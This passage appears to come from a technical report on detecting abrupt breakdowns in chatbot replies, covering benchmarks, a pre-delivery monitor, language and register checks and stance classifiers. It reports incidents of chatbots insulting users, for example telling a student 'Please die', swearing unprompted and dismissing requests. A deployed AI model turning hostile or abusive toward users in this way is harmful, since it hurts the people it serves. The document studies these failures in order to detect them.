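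The label with the most votes becomes the correct answer. Many researchers first merge "possible breakdown" with "breakdown", which can change the result. Suppose 15 people judge a turn, and six choose "not a breakdown", five "possible breakdown" and four "breakdown". With three labels, "not a breakdown" wins. With the two merged, "breakdown" wins by nine votes to six.

Annotators disagree a great deal. The organisers measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

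κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is how often two annotators agree about a turn and *C* is how often they would agree if they picked labels at random in the overall proportions. Kappa was 0.20 for three labels and 0.27 for two. Annotators chose one of the two breakdown labels about 63% of the time, so *C* = 0.63² + 0.37² ≈ 0.53, which makes *A* about 0.66. Two people therefore agreed on about 66% of turns, when chance alone would have given 53%.

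A typical annotator would therefore match the majority on between 66% and 78% of turns. The low figure applies if people split evenly on some turns and agree completely on the rest, and the high one if every turn is equally contested. A program can do better than a typical annotator because it only has to predict the majority's view. But that majority depends partly on who happens to be on the panel. If 55% of all possible annotators would call a turn a breakdown, a panel of 15 will still vote the other way about 35% of the time, and even a program that always predicted the view of most possible annotators would get those cases wrong. The best attainable accuracy is below 100%, by an amount that depends on how many turns are close calls.

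Better instructions might not make annotators agree much more. DBDC3 Task Organizers' *Dataset for DBDC3* reports that agreement rose only slightly when annotators had to label whole conversations instead of parts. Disagreement matters less for the incidents in this report, because few people would hesitate to call "Please die" a breakdown. A monitor could therefore get a mediocre score on this benchmark because of borderline replies and still catch the worst ones.

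### A monitor that reads replies before delivery

Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, built a monitor for the gap between generation and delivery. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The process has three steps:

1. The chatbot's main model drafts a reply.
2. The monitor receives the conversation and the draft. It produces a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation.
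3. If the label is "breakdown", or if it is "non-breakdown" with confidence below a threshold *T*, a larger model writes a new reply with the explanation as guidance. Otherwise the user gets the draft.

To train the monitor, Ghassel and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, explain each human label in the fifth challenge's English and Japanese data. The monitor, a small model, then learned to produce both the label and the explanation. It takes less than half a second per turn on a single data-centre chip.

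The monitor was also tested on BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 customer-service phone calls. BETOLD counts a call as a breakdown if the customer hangs up or asks for a transfer late in the call, which happens in about 33% of calls. To protect privacy, the dataset replaces people's words with summaries such as "Intent: Disagree".

The table compares the monitor's accuracy with that of the best earlier system and several larger models. The larger models had no special training for the task, only instructions and, in one row, four labelled examples.

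| System | English | Japanese | BETOLD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier best, from Lin and Ng | 77.9% | 76.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 73.2% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| The monitor | 81.5% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 77.9% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7% | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four examples | 84.0% | 71.4% | 76.7% |

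In English, the small monitor does about as well as models many times its size. In Japanese, it is almost nine percentage points below the earlier best, which Ghassel and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Japanese in Llama 3.1 8B's original training data. On BETOLD, the monitor is right for about 67% of calls, the same as if it always answered "no breakdown", but it catches roughly 70% of the breakdowns. BETOLD is also a weak test of detecting breakdowns before delivery, because the model is given the entire call before answering.

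Ghassel and colleagues report even higher scores, 85.5% in English and 89.0% in Japanese, for large models that first made up similar conversations to reason from. They tried this resource-intensive method on only a tenth of the data. With about 195 English turns, the margin of error is about five points either way, so 85.5% is not clearly better than 81.5%.

The improvement over the earlier best in English is also less certain than it looks. Lin and Ng kept the three labels separate, and *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) points out that scores on merged labels are not directly comparable with theirs. The two studies may also have used different test turns. Ghassel and colleagues used 1,950 English turns, which matches the size of Lin and Ng's development set rather than their 1,940-turn test set.

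Mayr and colleagues' own experiment raises a larger doubt. They ran GPT-4o on 1,950 English turns from the same round, using merged labels and a prompt from an earlier paper by Ghassel's group. The model's accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 81.4% in the table. Their improved prompt, which lists the types of error to look for, reached 66.9%. About 66% of the turns were breakdowns, so a program that always answered "breakdown" would have done about as well. In Japanese, the two groups' GPT-4o results are close, at 81.9% and 79.2%. Neither paper explains the gap in English, and until someone does, the monitor's 81.5% needs an independent check.

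### Recall of 88% at a flag rate of 70%

At the default threshold, *T* = 0.5, the monitor's recall on English is about 88%, and it escalates about 70% of turns to the larger model. Ghassel and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, but one can work it out from their accuracy and F1 scores. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and they give it for breakdowns and for normal turns. Together with the recall, these scores imply roughly the following counts for every 1,000 English turns:

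| | Escalated | Delivered as drafted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakdowns | 580 | 80 | 660 |
| Normal turns | 105 | 235 | 340 |
| All turns | 685 | 315 | 1,000 |

The monitor escalates most turns, including 105 of the 340 normal ones, a false positive rate of about 31%. Its precision is still about 85% (580 of 685 escalated turns) because most turns in the test set are breakdowns.

The challenge's datasets typically contain many breakdowns. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) lists 39.4% of the third round's English test turns as breakdowns and another 22.8% as possible breakdowns. In ordinary traffic, nearly every reply is normal. If one reply in a hundred were a breakdown and error rates stayed the same, the monitor would escalate about 32% of replies, and only about 3% of those would be breakdowns.

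Changing *T* would not solve this problem. The monitor escalates every reply that it labels a breakdown, whatever its confidence, so *T* can only add escalations. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 on BETOLD lifted recall from roughly 70% to over 90% but also increased escalations. Lowering it below 0.5 changed almost nothing. To get fewer false alarms, an operator would need a different rule, such as escalating only when the monitor is very confident of a breakdown. How well that rule worked would depend on the quality of the confidence scores. On English, the typical gap between the monitor's confidence and the share of annotators who saw a breakdown is about 22 percentage points.

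Ghassel and colleagues deliberately made the monitor lean towards false alarms by merging "possible breakdown" into "breakdown". They reasoned that a missed breakdown often does more harm than an unnecessary intervention. This choice is easier to defend when the intervention is a rewrite by a better model than when it is an error message.

Ghassel and colleagues estimate that their system is 54% cheaper than having the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, write every reply, but they assume that only 10% of turns need to be escalated for rewriting. At their prices, the largest model would cost 4.6 cents for a 15-turn conversation. In their system, the main model costs 1.4 cents and the monitor 0.4 cents before any escalation. Escalating 70% of turns would add 3.2 cents, for a total of 5.0 cents, which is more than using the largest model alone. At an escalation rate of 31%, the total would be 3.2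 cents, a saving of about 30%.

### Repairing a flagged reply

To test the last step, Ghassel and colleagues took 100 breakdowns that the monitor had correctly detected in the English test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each reply using the monitor's explanation, and a separate evaluation by a language model judged that 97 of the new replies resolved the breakdown. In one case, a chatbot had said in a single turn that it did not play video games and that it liked playing them. The new reply kept only the second claim.

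The sample leaves out the breakdowns that the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 88% of breakdowns and the larger model repairs 97% of those, the whole system fixes about 85%. The sample also leaves out the normal replies that the monitor escalates by mistake, so the experiment does not show whether rewriting makes good replies worse. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones.

How much the explanations helped is also unclear, because the experiment didn't test Claude's rewrites without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far more capable than the chatbots that produced the original replies, and might have answered well without the explanations. Explanations can also easily be wrong. When Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o name the types of error in 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, at least one type it named matched the annotators' in only 53% of cases.

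### Finding the turn where a conversation goes wrong

Unlike the challenge, which treats each turn separately, *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program that follows a conversation turn by turn can find where the conversation first goes wrong. Burdisso and colleagues had two copies of a recent language model, Gemma 4 31B, play a customer and a service agent in 24 tasks, such as booking a doctor's appointment. They then reran each conversation with the same random seed, so that it began the same way. At a chosen turn, they secretly gave the agent a bad instruction, such as to follow the procedure for a different task, skip steps, pursue another goal or answer everything with a question. The agent's sentences stay fluent and plausible, but the conversation "forks" away from the proper procedure. The collection has 2,134 normal conversations and 34,144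 forked ones.

Their simple detectors compute an embedding of each turn and assign the turn to the nearest cluster of similar ones, such as turns that ask for a name. They learn from normal conversations how often each cluster follows the two before it. One detector raises an alarm at the first turn whose probability is too low, and another at the first sudden jump in surprisal. Two variants also allow for turns that fall between clusters.

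| Method | Forked conversations flagged | Normal conversations flagged | Average distance from the fork |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four simple detectors, turn by turn | 93–95% | 12–16% | 1.9–2.2 turns |
| Five prompted models, whole conversation | 72–83% | 10–30% | 4.5–6.5 turns |
| The same models, also given the correct procedure | 93–97% | 17–82% | 1.8–2.6 turns |

The simple detectors beat much larger models, even though the larger models could read the conversation to its end. But the simple detectors had the advantage of training on normal conversations about the same 24 tasks, by the same simulated speakers. Conversations with a bank's booking assistant could provide similar training data. A general chatbot might discuss grandparents in one turn and bread in the next, so a detector would have no standard procedure to learn.

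These false positive rates are per conversation. Normal conversations average 15.5 turns, so flagging 12.5% of them means a false alarm on about 0.9% of turns if the alarms are spread evenly. That is far below the 31% of Ghassel and colleagues' monitor, but the DialFork detectors worked with much more predictable conversations.

An average distance of two turns is too far for a monitor that holds back replies. The count includes both speakers' turns, so an alarm two turns late comes after the user has read the bad reply and answered it. Some alarms may be triggered by that answer. In one simplified example, the agent announces a booking that it has not discussed and the customer writes "What?! Which one?!", which would be an unusual turn in a normal conversation. The 93–95% also includes every forked conversation that a detector flagged at any point. Once a conversation forks, the agent keeps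 following the bad instruction to the end, so a detector has several chances to flag it, whereas a monitor would have only one chance to catch a single hostile reply like Gemini's.

People also have trouble locating the turn where a dialogue goes wrong. Annotators who knew what the bad instruction was identified the exact turn in 67% of cases and came within one agent turn in 77%.

### Noticing when the user changes the subject

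A monitor has to notice a change of subject before it can allow for it. *Beyond Continuity* measures how well ten language models notice such changes when given instructions but no examples. Each test conversation joins the openings of unrelated conversations, so the correct answer at each join is that the topic has changed.

On conversations made of factual questions and answers, OpenAI's o3 reached an F1 score of 0.97 for detecting changes of topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.87. GPT-4o scored 0.70, and Mistral 7B, a small model that could check every message with little compute, scored 0.21. The first three models reason at length before they answer, which would add to the user's wait. Reasoning does not guarantee a high score, since a 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also reasons and scored 0.37.

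The best models did worse on casual chat, where GPT-4o mini had the top score of 0.81 and o3 fell to 0.76. This may be partly because people drift between subjects when they chat, while the scoring counts only the joins as real changes. When the test included a phrase announcing the new subject, o3's score rose to 0.86. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in a conversation.

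A monitor must detect a change and then disregard the earlier turns. The study asked each model to list which previous turns were still relevant. At a join the correct answer is none, but GPT-4o mini listed at least one earlier turn at every join in the casual chats, even though it was the best at spotting them. A monitor built on it might detect that the student has moved on to pancakes and still give the recipe a low score because it is unrelated to her essay.

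All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The study covers only changes that the user makes, so it did not test whether a model notices when a chatbot changes the subject by itself, as Grok did with South Africa.

### Old chatbots and current models

The chatbots in the breakdown challenge were much weaker than current ones. According to Ghassel and colleagues, some followed hand-written rules, some picked replies from a stored collection, and some generated text with early neural networks. Ghassel and colleagues argue that the data is still useful because the types of error have not changed. Current models also contradict themselves, ignore questions and give wrong information.

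That argument is fair for everyday errors but weaker for abrupt shifts. A chatbot that picks from stored replies will not put Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence or become incoherent after four good paragraphs. The breakdown labels do not quite match abrupt shifts either. Annotators might not label a stray character a breakdown, since it may not stop anyone from continuing the conversation, but they might well apply the label to a dull or evasive answer that involves no abrupt shift.

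The monitor could perform better on current models than on the challenge data, where even the normal turns come from weak chatbots and many are probably borderline. A current model's normal replies are more clearly normal, so the false positive rate could be well below 31%. A sudden failure should also stand out more after twenty good turns than in a conversation where two-thirds of the turns are already bad.

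Other evidence suggests that the task remained hard as chatbots improved. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) took 1,634 replies by four later chatbots, including BlenderBot 2, from an existing dataset. Each reply had labels from two separate rounds of human annotation. They used Lin and Ng's classifier to find replies that ignored the user or were irrelevant, and an early version of ChatGPT to find these and seven other kinds of behaviour. ChatGPT often did better than the specialised classifiers, but both fell short of human annotators.

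Mayr and colleagues came closer to current systems by running their detector on two assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o play difficult users and counted the breakdowns the detector reported. Because the counts came from the detector itself, they don't show how many were false alarms. Measuring false alarms would take a large, human-labeled sample of ordinary replies from a current model. Measuring recall on abrupt shifts would also take a collection of real ones, and companies rarely publish conversations that contain them.

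## Measuring a change of register or language

A program can catch a stray Thai character in an English answer without any training examples, because a computer stores every character as a number that identifies its script. A change of register is harder to detect because it shows mainly in how often certain words and constructions occur, and a short reply contains few of either.

### Script and language

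Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, gives each script its own ranges of numbers, such as 3584 to 3711 for Thai. A script check flags a candidate reply if any character falls outside the expected ranges. The check takes almost no computation, and it would have caught the characters that Anthropic's configuration error put into Claude's English replies.

Researchers use the term "language confusion" for output in a language the user did not ask for. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, measured it by having commercial models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error. GPT-5-Chat put Latin letters into 0.67% of its translations and Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57%. Claude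 Sonnet 4's rates were 0.35% and zero, and those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were 5.07% and 2.27%. The models date from 2025 and the test makes the error likely, so these rates are weak evidence about English conversations in 2026.

One wrong word is enough to spoil a reply, and averages can hide it. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of tasks that called for answers in Korean. On average, 99.84% of the words passed a script check, but only 91.02% of the replies passed in full. A monitor should therefore score a reply by its worst word. They report nine false positives among 10,937 flags, a precision of 99.9%, but stray words were fairly common in their tests, and precision would fall where they are rarer. Their main setting also ignores English words, because English abbreviations, technical terms and headings are normal in many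 languages, so it would miss an English sentence that appeared in a Korean answer for no reason.

Legitimate mixing of scripts is the main cause of false alarms. Translations, quotations, language lessons and program code with Chinese comments all need more than one script. Zhang and colleagues try to allow for this with a small neural network that takes the chatbot's internal state as input before each token and blocks scripts that seem out of place. On the translation test, it cut the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%. In a separate set of cases they collected, where people had judged the model's use of English natural, the network allowed the English 86.7% of the time and wrongly blocked the rest. That error rate would be high for a monitor that withheld whole replies, but here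 the model just generates a different token and continues.

A script check cannot tell Spanish from English, since both use the Latin alphabet. For that a monitor needs a language identifier, a classifier that recognises languages from their words and typical sequences of letters. Researchers often use a free one called fastText, and they apply it to different amounts of text:

- *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) runs it on each line and on the whole reply, and adds a script check on each token.
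- *OLA* (2026) runs it on each sentence and takes a majority vote, which deliberately forgives borrowed names and technical terms.
- *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a stricter rule from an earlier benchmark, under which a reply passes only if every line is in the right language.

The choice matters for a reply like Grok 4.5's, in which fragments of German and Chinese appeared after four normal paragraphs. A majority vote would probably have passed it as English. The strict rule might have caught it, but under that rule any line can cause a false alarm. If the identifier misclassified 1% of correct lines, independently, a 20-line reply would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

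Language identifiers also make more errors on short lines. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), an identifier was 80% accurate on very short, sometimes mixed-language outputs taken from the intermediate layers of a language model, even though a label counted as correct if it matched the language of any word in the output. An operator could reduce false alarms by skipping very short lines and acting only on high-confidence labels.

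The monitor also has to work out which language to expect. If someone writing in English asks for changes to a Korean letter, a good reply might say "Here is the revised draft:" in English and then continue in Korean. *OLA* handles this by having GPT-4o separate the introduction from the draft, then checking only the draft. That takes far more computation than looking up characters.

### Invented words and repetition

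A dictionary check counts the words in a reply that are not in any word list. It catches strings of letters that only look like words, but it also flags surnames, new product names and variable names. Comparing the reply with the conversation helps, since a strange word that the user has already typed is probably fine. The check misses word salad made of real words, such as Grok's "match it without your and they two for planets".

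Repetition is easy to measure. A program lists every run of three consecutive words and calculates

repetition = 1 − (number of different runs / total number of runs).

*Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) describes a real case in which Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, kept repeating "THE RESULT IS THE RESULT". Twenty copies of that phrase contain 100 words and 98 three-word runs, only five of them different, so the repetition score is 1 − 5/98, or about 0.95. Ordinary prose scores close to zero. Song lyrics, tables and some code score higher, so the threshold should depend on what the user asked for.

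A loop can also distort other counts. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found 316 uses of one swear word in the model's working notes from 2,655 attempts at tasks, but 241 of them came from two runaway attempts. A monitor that counted swear words without checking for repetition would misclassify a loop as a very strong change of register.

### Counting the features of a register

The standard way to measure register comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who counted 67 features, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives, in 481 English texts for *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He then reduced the counts to a few dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of measurements that rise and fall together. The most important dimension runs from "involved" language, such as a chat between friends, to "informational" language, such as an official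 report. Involved language typically has more contractions, present-tense verbs and uses of "you", while informational language has more nouns, long words and prepositions.

To place a text on this dimension, a program first converts each feature's rate into a standard score,

*z* = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation,

where the average and standard deviation come from a large reference collection. It then adds up the *z* scores of the involved features and subtracts those of the informational ones. A high total means that the text resembles conversation.

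These counts are reliable only for long texts. Biber's written samples were about 2,000 words each, but many chatbot replies are under 100. A feature that occurs 20 times per 1,000 words appears on average once in a 50-word reply, but by chance it will be missing from about 36% of such replies. Their scores will then change even though their register hasn't.

A simpler measure, proposed by Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele in 1999, needs only the part of speech of each word:

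formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2,

with each class as a percentage of all words. The result runs from 0 to 100. "You are a stain on the universe", from Gemini's message to the student, has two nouns, two articles and a preposition among its seven words, and scores 71. "You've got this" has only pronouns and verbs, and scores 0. A monitor that looked for a sudden drop in formality would flag the encouragement and pass the insult.

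Formality classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. One widely used collection, which Sudha Rao and Joel Tetreault published in 2018, pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites by crowdworkers, and formal sentences with informal rewrites. A classifier trained on such pairs can use clues that parts of speech don't capture, such as slang, missing capitals and strings of exclamation marks. But it measures only formality, so it can miss an insult that is formally worded. Detecting hostility towards the user requires a measure of stance.

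### Distance from the model's own earlier turns

A monitor needs to know whether a reply's register is unusual for this conversation. It can use the model's own earlier turns as a baseline. For *m* features, the distance of a new turn from the baseline is

*D* = (1 / *m*) × Σ |*x*ⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the value of feature *j* in the new turn, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the earlier turns. Suppose that a model has produced three turns and then produces a fourth that is much more abrupt:

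| Feature | Earlier turns | Mean | Standard deviation | New turn | Distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words per sentence | 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Contractions per 100 words | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The average distance is *D* = 6.5. If the new turn had 21 words per sentence and three contractions per 100 words, *D* would be 0.75.

Three turns are too few for a reliable standard deviation. If all three averaged 20 words per sentence, σ would be zero and the formula would fail. A practical monitor would combine the spread in this conversation with the spread in many others, relying more on this one as it grew. The model's first reply has no earlier turns, so the monitor would have to compare it with typical replies.

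Style embeddings replace hand-picked features with learned ones. In 2022, Anna Wegmann, Marijn Schraagen and Dong Nguyen trained a style embedding model on Reddit comments in groups of three: a comment, another by the same author and one by a different author. Training moves the first comment's embedding closer to that of the comment by the same author than to that of the comment by the different author. In the most useful version, the comment by the different author comes from the same conversation as the first, so the two are probably about the same topic and the model has to learn something other than topic to tell them apart. If **v** is the style embedding of a new turn and **b** is the average of the embeddings of earlier turns, the distance between them is 1 − cos(**v**, **b**).

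### Finding where the author changes

A style embedding can only help a monitor if a sudden break in register looks like a change of author. The nearest well-tested task is finding where the author changes within a document. PAN, a long-running series of competitions on authorship, has included this task in several rounds, using text from Reddit. Recent rounds have three levels of difficulty. On the easy level, the topic varies, so a change of topic often indicates a change of author. Topics vary less on the medium level, and on the hard level the whole document is about one topic.

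In 2024, programs had to compare neighbouring paragraphs. According to the organisers' overview, the best F1 scores were about 0.99 on the easy level and 0.86 on the hard one. In 2025, programs had to compare neighbouring sentences, which provide much less evidence of style. An entry by Gleb Schmidt and colleagues scored 0.92 on the easy level, 0.83 on the medium one and 0.72 on the hard one. They singled out short sentences with little recognisable style as particularly difficult. Because the two rounds used different data and the scores come from different programs, the gap between 0.86 and 0.72 does not cleanly measure the effect of length. The drop from easy to hard within each round is better evidence that the programs relied partly on topic.

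The hard level is the better guide for a monitor, because users often change topic and a monitor that treated each change as a new author would flag many good replies. A monitor also has some advantages: the exact start of each turn is given, and late in a conversation there are thousands of words by the same model to compare with. "Get lost" after an hour of polite help with code is also a larger change than the one between two Reddit users discussing the same news. But changes of author are common in PAN's documents, so even a detector that scores 0.86 on them would have poor precision where abrupt shifts are very rare.

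### Departures from the assistant's usual register

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether a chatbot's register lasts through a long coding session. Programming assistants usually sound helpful and impersonal, and many deny having preferences. The researchers copied a real session up to a chosen point and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. In one example, the model said it had no preferences after the filler, but chose Python after the real session.

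Another language model rated each answer from 0 (far from the assistant's usual register) to 3 (fully in it). For 17 of the 23 models, the average rating was at least 0.30 points lower after one representative session than after filler. In a later test in September 2026, ratings fell by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and hardly at all for GPT-6.

To check that the effect did not come only from the rater, Ding and colleagues also computed six numbers from each answer:

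- the rate of disclaimers such as "as an AI";
- the rate of expressive phrases such as "I love";
- whether the answer commits to a particular favourite;
- the number of em dashes;
- the number of paragraph breaks;
- the logarithm of the answer's length.

The direction in which these numbers varied most accounted for 35% of their total variation and roughly matched the ratings. This supports the finding, but half of the features suit questions about the model's preferences and would be much less useful for assessing an answer to a homework question.

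The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the main rater's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of only 0.165 points. Among five raters from different model families, the average rating fell for some and rose for others. A monitor that uses a language model to rate register could therefore give very different results depending on the model.

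The change was already present when Ding and colleagues first measured it in the 57 sessions, and it lessened slightly afterwards. A baseline built from the model's earlier turns in the same session would soon include the change, so the monitor would not flag it. That is acceptable for a monitor of abrupt shifts, but an operator who also wanted to catch lasting changes would need a fixed baseline from outside the conversation.

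ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026 was more abrupt. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes a casual chat about a television series. ChatGPT used the f-word before he did. A monitor could easily detect a swear word that neither party had used before. But Barlow had already written "God damn" and complained about the characters. According to the Russian site Lifehacker.ru, OpenAI's published rules say its models should avoid profanity by default, but the context or the user's style can override this.

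Swearing is more common in text that users rarely see. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) searched 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models and found swear words from 14 models, all released since mid-July 2026. Most of the swearing was in the models' reasoning, the notes they write before and between actions. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, against 39% overall, and that final outputs stayed mostly clean. Swearing in the reasoning is thus a sign that the model is stuck. A register monitor should score the reply separately from the reasoning so that it doesn't block polite replies because of words the user won't see.

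### A baseline for each speaker

The benefit of a speaker-specific baseline is easier to test on people, because their habits of speech vary so widely. In *PersonaDrift*, Lai and Mihailidis (2025) used interviews with caregivers to create eight characters with dementia, and simulated 60 days of each character's replies to a reminder system. They made some replies gradually flatter in tone or more off-topic. To detect the off-topic replies, they compared a classifier trained on each character's own labelled replies with a general one trained on the other seven characters.

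The personal classifier did better in 13 of 24 comparisons, the general one did better in two, and nine were ties. The largest gain was for a cheerful, highly expressive character, for whom F1 rose from 0.385 to 1.000 when the change was fast. The general classifier had scored this character's off-topic replies higher than the normal ones in 99.5% of random pairs, but its threshold was wrong for this character. This suggests that adjusting a monitor's threshold to each conversation could bring much of the benefit without training a new model.

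The personal classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same person's off-topic replies, which a monitor would not have in a new chatbot conversation. Lai and Mihailidis also tried methods that learn only from replies presumed to be normal. One predicted the embedding of each reply from the previous five and flagged large errors, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.76. For flattened tone, a method that used the average of the first ten replies as its baseline did much better, with scores between 0.87 and 1.00. This result is encouraging because tone and length are closer to register than topic is. But a language model wrote all the replies, and real people's replies are less regular.

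### Why the baseline moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured sentence complexity in five collections of human conversations, for example by counting the levels of structure in each sentence. The speakers' sentences tended to become more similar in complexity. Conversations between people and chatbots showed no significant convergence on any single measure. However, Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found more adaptation with chatbots than between people, measured mainly by the length of what each party wrote. Evidence on whether chatbots gradually match their users is therefore mixed, and the results probably depend on the model and on what researchers measure.

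When two chatbots talk to each other, one can gradually adopt the other's language and even its stance. Luo and Laban (2026) studied this "echoing" in *SPASM*. To measure related changes in a model's assigned character, they asked it the same questions before the conversation and again at turn *t*, then calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. Because the baseline is fixed, this measure can reveal slow drift, but it also keeps counting a change as a departure long after the user has asked for it.

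A moving baseline gives recent turns more weight. After each turn, the monitor updates it as

**b**ₜ = λ**v**ₜ + (1 − λ)**b**ₜ₋₁,

where **v**ₜ is the style embedding of the latest turn and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, three turns in a new style make up about 49% of the baseline. A higher λ adapts faster, but one odd reply then has more influence on what counts as normal. The monitor should leave flagged replies out of the update, or an insult that reached the user would make the next one look less unusual.

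No choice of λ makes distance from the baseline a reliable sign of a fault when the user has explicitly asked for a change of register or language. If a user asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate, the next reply should be far from the baseline. A faulty reply that ignored the request and stayed formal would have a distance close to zero.

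## Measuring a change of stance

A chatbot can reverse its opinion or turn on the user without becoming less formal, so detecting these shifts requires a measure of stance. In *The Stance Triangle* (2007), the linguist John Du Bois writes that a speaker taking a stance does three things at once: evaluates something, takes a position through that evaluation, and aligns with or against the listener. Yuanbao's reply "Can't you debug it yourself?" evaluates the task as trivial, expresses annoyance at the request, and sides against the user.

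A monitor has to separate stance towards a claim from stance towards the user, because either can change without the other. For example, "I'm sorry, but the museum is shut on Mondays" contradicts the user's belief in a friendly way, while "Yes, obviously, as any child knows" agrees with the user but belittles them. Gemini's hostile message to the student in Michigan did not contradict anything it had said about grandparents, so a check on claims alone would not have flagged it.

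### Stance classifiers

A stance classifier takes a text and a target, such as a person, a policy or a claim, and labels the text's stance on the target as "favour", "against" or "neither". Stance can differ from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy. In a conversation, the classifier also needs the earlier turns, because the stance of a reply like "Exactly!" depends on what it responds to.

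Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested current models on 3,006 pairs of English texts and targets, and on 2,584 Chinese conversations in which they had to label the last message. One model, Jev, only picks answers from a fixed list. The others are general language models, run with reasoning switched off. The last row shows a small model trained specifically for each test.

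| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | 79.3% | 61.0% |

The cheaper models lose the most accuracy on conversations, which is a drawback for a monitor that has to check every reply. Jev labelled all the English texts for 7 cents, while GPT-5.6 cost $3.90. The two tests differ in language as well as form, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to conversation alone.

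The targets in the Chinese test are also absent from its training data. According to *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the dataset, conventional classifiers tend to do poorly on targets they have not been trained on. The best system in that paper had an F1 score of 44%, averaged over the three labels. GPT-5.6 reached 74% on the same test without training on any target.

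However, a system can score higher on new targets than on familiar ones. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to classify the stance of Arabic tweets. The winning system scored 0.90 on women driving, a topic close to one in the training data, and 0.94 on electric cars and a new school calendar, which were unlike any topic in that data. One likely reason is that 70% of the tweets about the calendar were against it, often bluntly. These scores average the F1 for "favour" and "against" and leave out "neither". The published three-label average implies that the winner's F1 for "neither" on women driving was about 0.20, although that test contained only 34 such tweets. A chatbot monitor would depend heavily on this label, because replies about homework or code mostly take no side.

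### From two labels to a shift score

The simplest shift score codes "against" as −1, "neither" as 0 and "favour" as 1, and subtracts one turn's label from the next:

shift = |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁|.

A score of 2 means a full reversal, from favour to against or the other way round.

Errors in either label can create a false shift or hide a real one. Suppose each label is right 75% of the time, about GPT-5.6's accuracy on the conversations, and errors on the two turns are independent. Both labels are then right in 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56% of cases. If the stance has not changed, the labels also match when both are wrong in the same way. If the two possible wrong labels are equally likely, this happens in 2 × 0.125² ≈ 3% of cases. The classifier would therefore falsely detect a shift in about 41% of the pairs where the stance had not changed.

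Most of those false shifts would be to or from "neither". GPT-5.6 made 620 errors involving that label and confused favour with against only 35 times. A monitor could avoid most false alarms by responding only to full reversals, between favour and against. Based on the scores and error counts that Li and colleagues report, GPT-5.6 would then produce a false reversal in an estimated 4% or so of pairs in which the speaker had kept to one side. For Jev, which confused favour with against 373 times, the estimate is above 20%. The stricter rule also misses changes from supporting a claim to avoiding it, and it catches a true reversal only when both labels are right.

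Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels may help. The stance of a turn is then *e*ₜ = *P*(favour) − *P*(against), and the shift is |*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁|, so an uncertain classification changes the score less than a confident one. But the monitor still needs a target, and nobody can list in advance everything a general chatbot might take a position on.

### A model contradicting its own earlier turns

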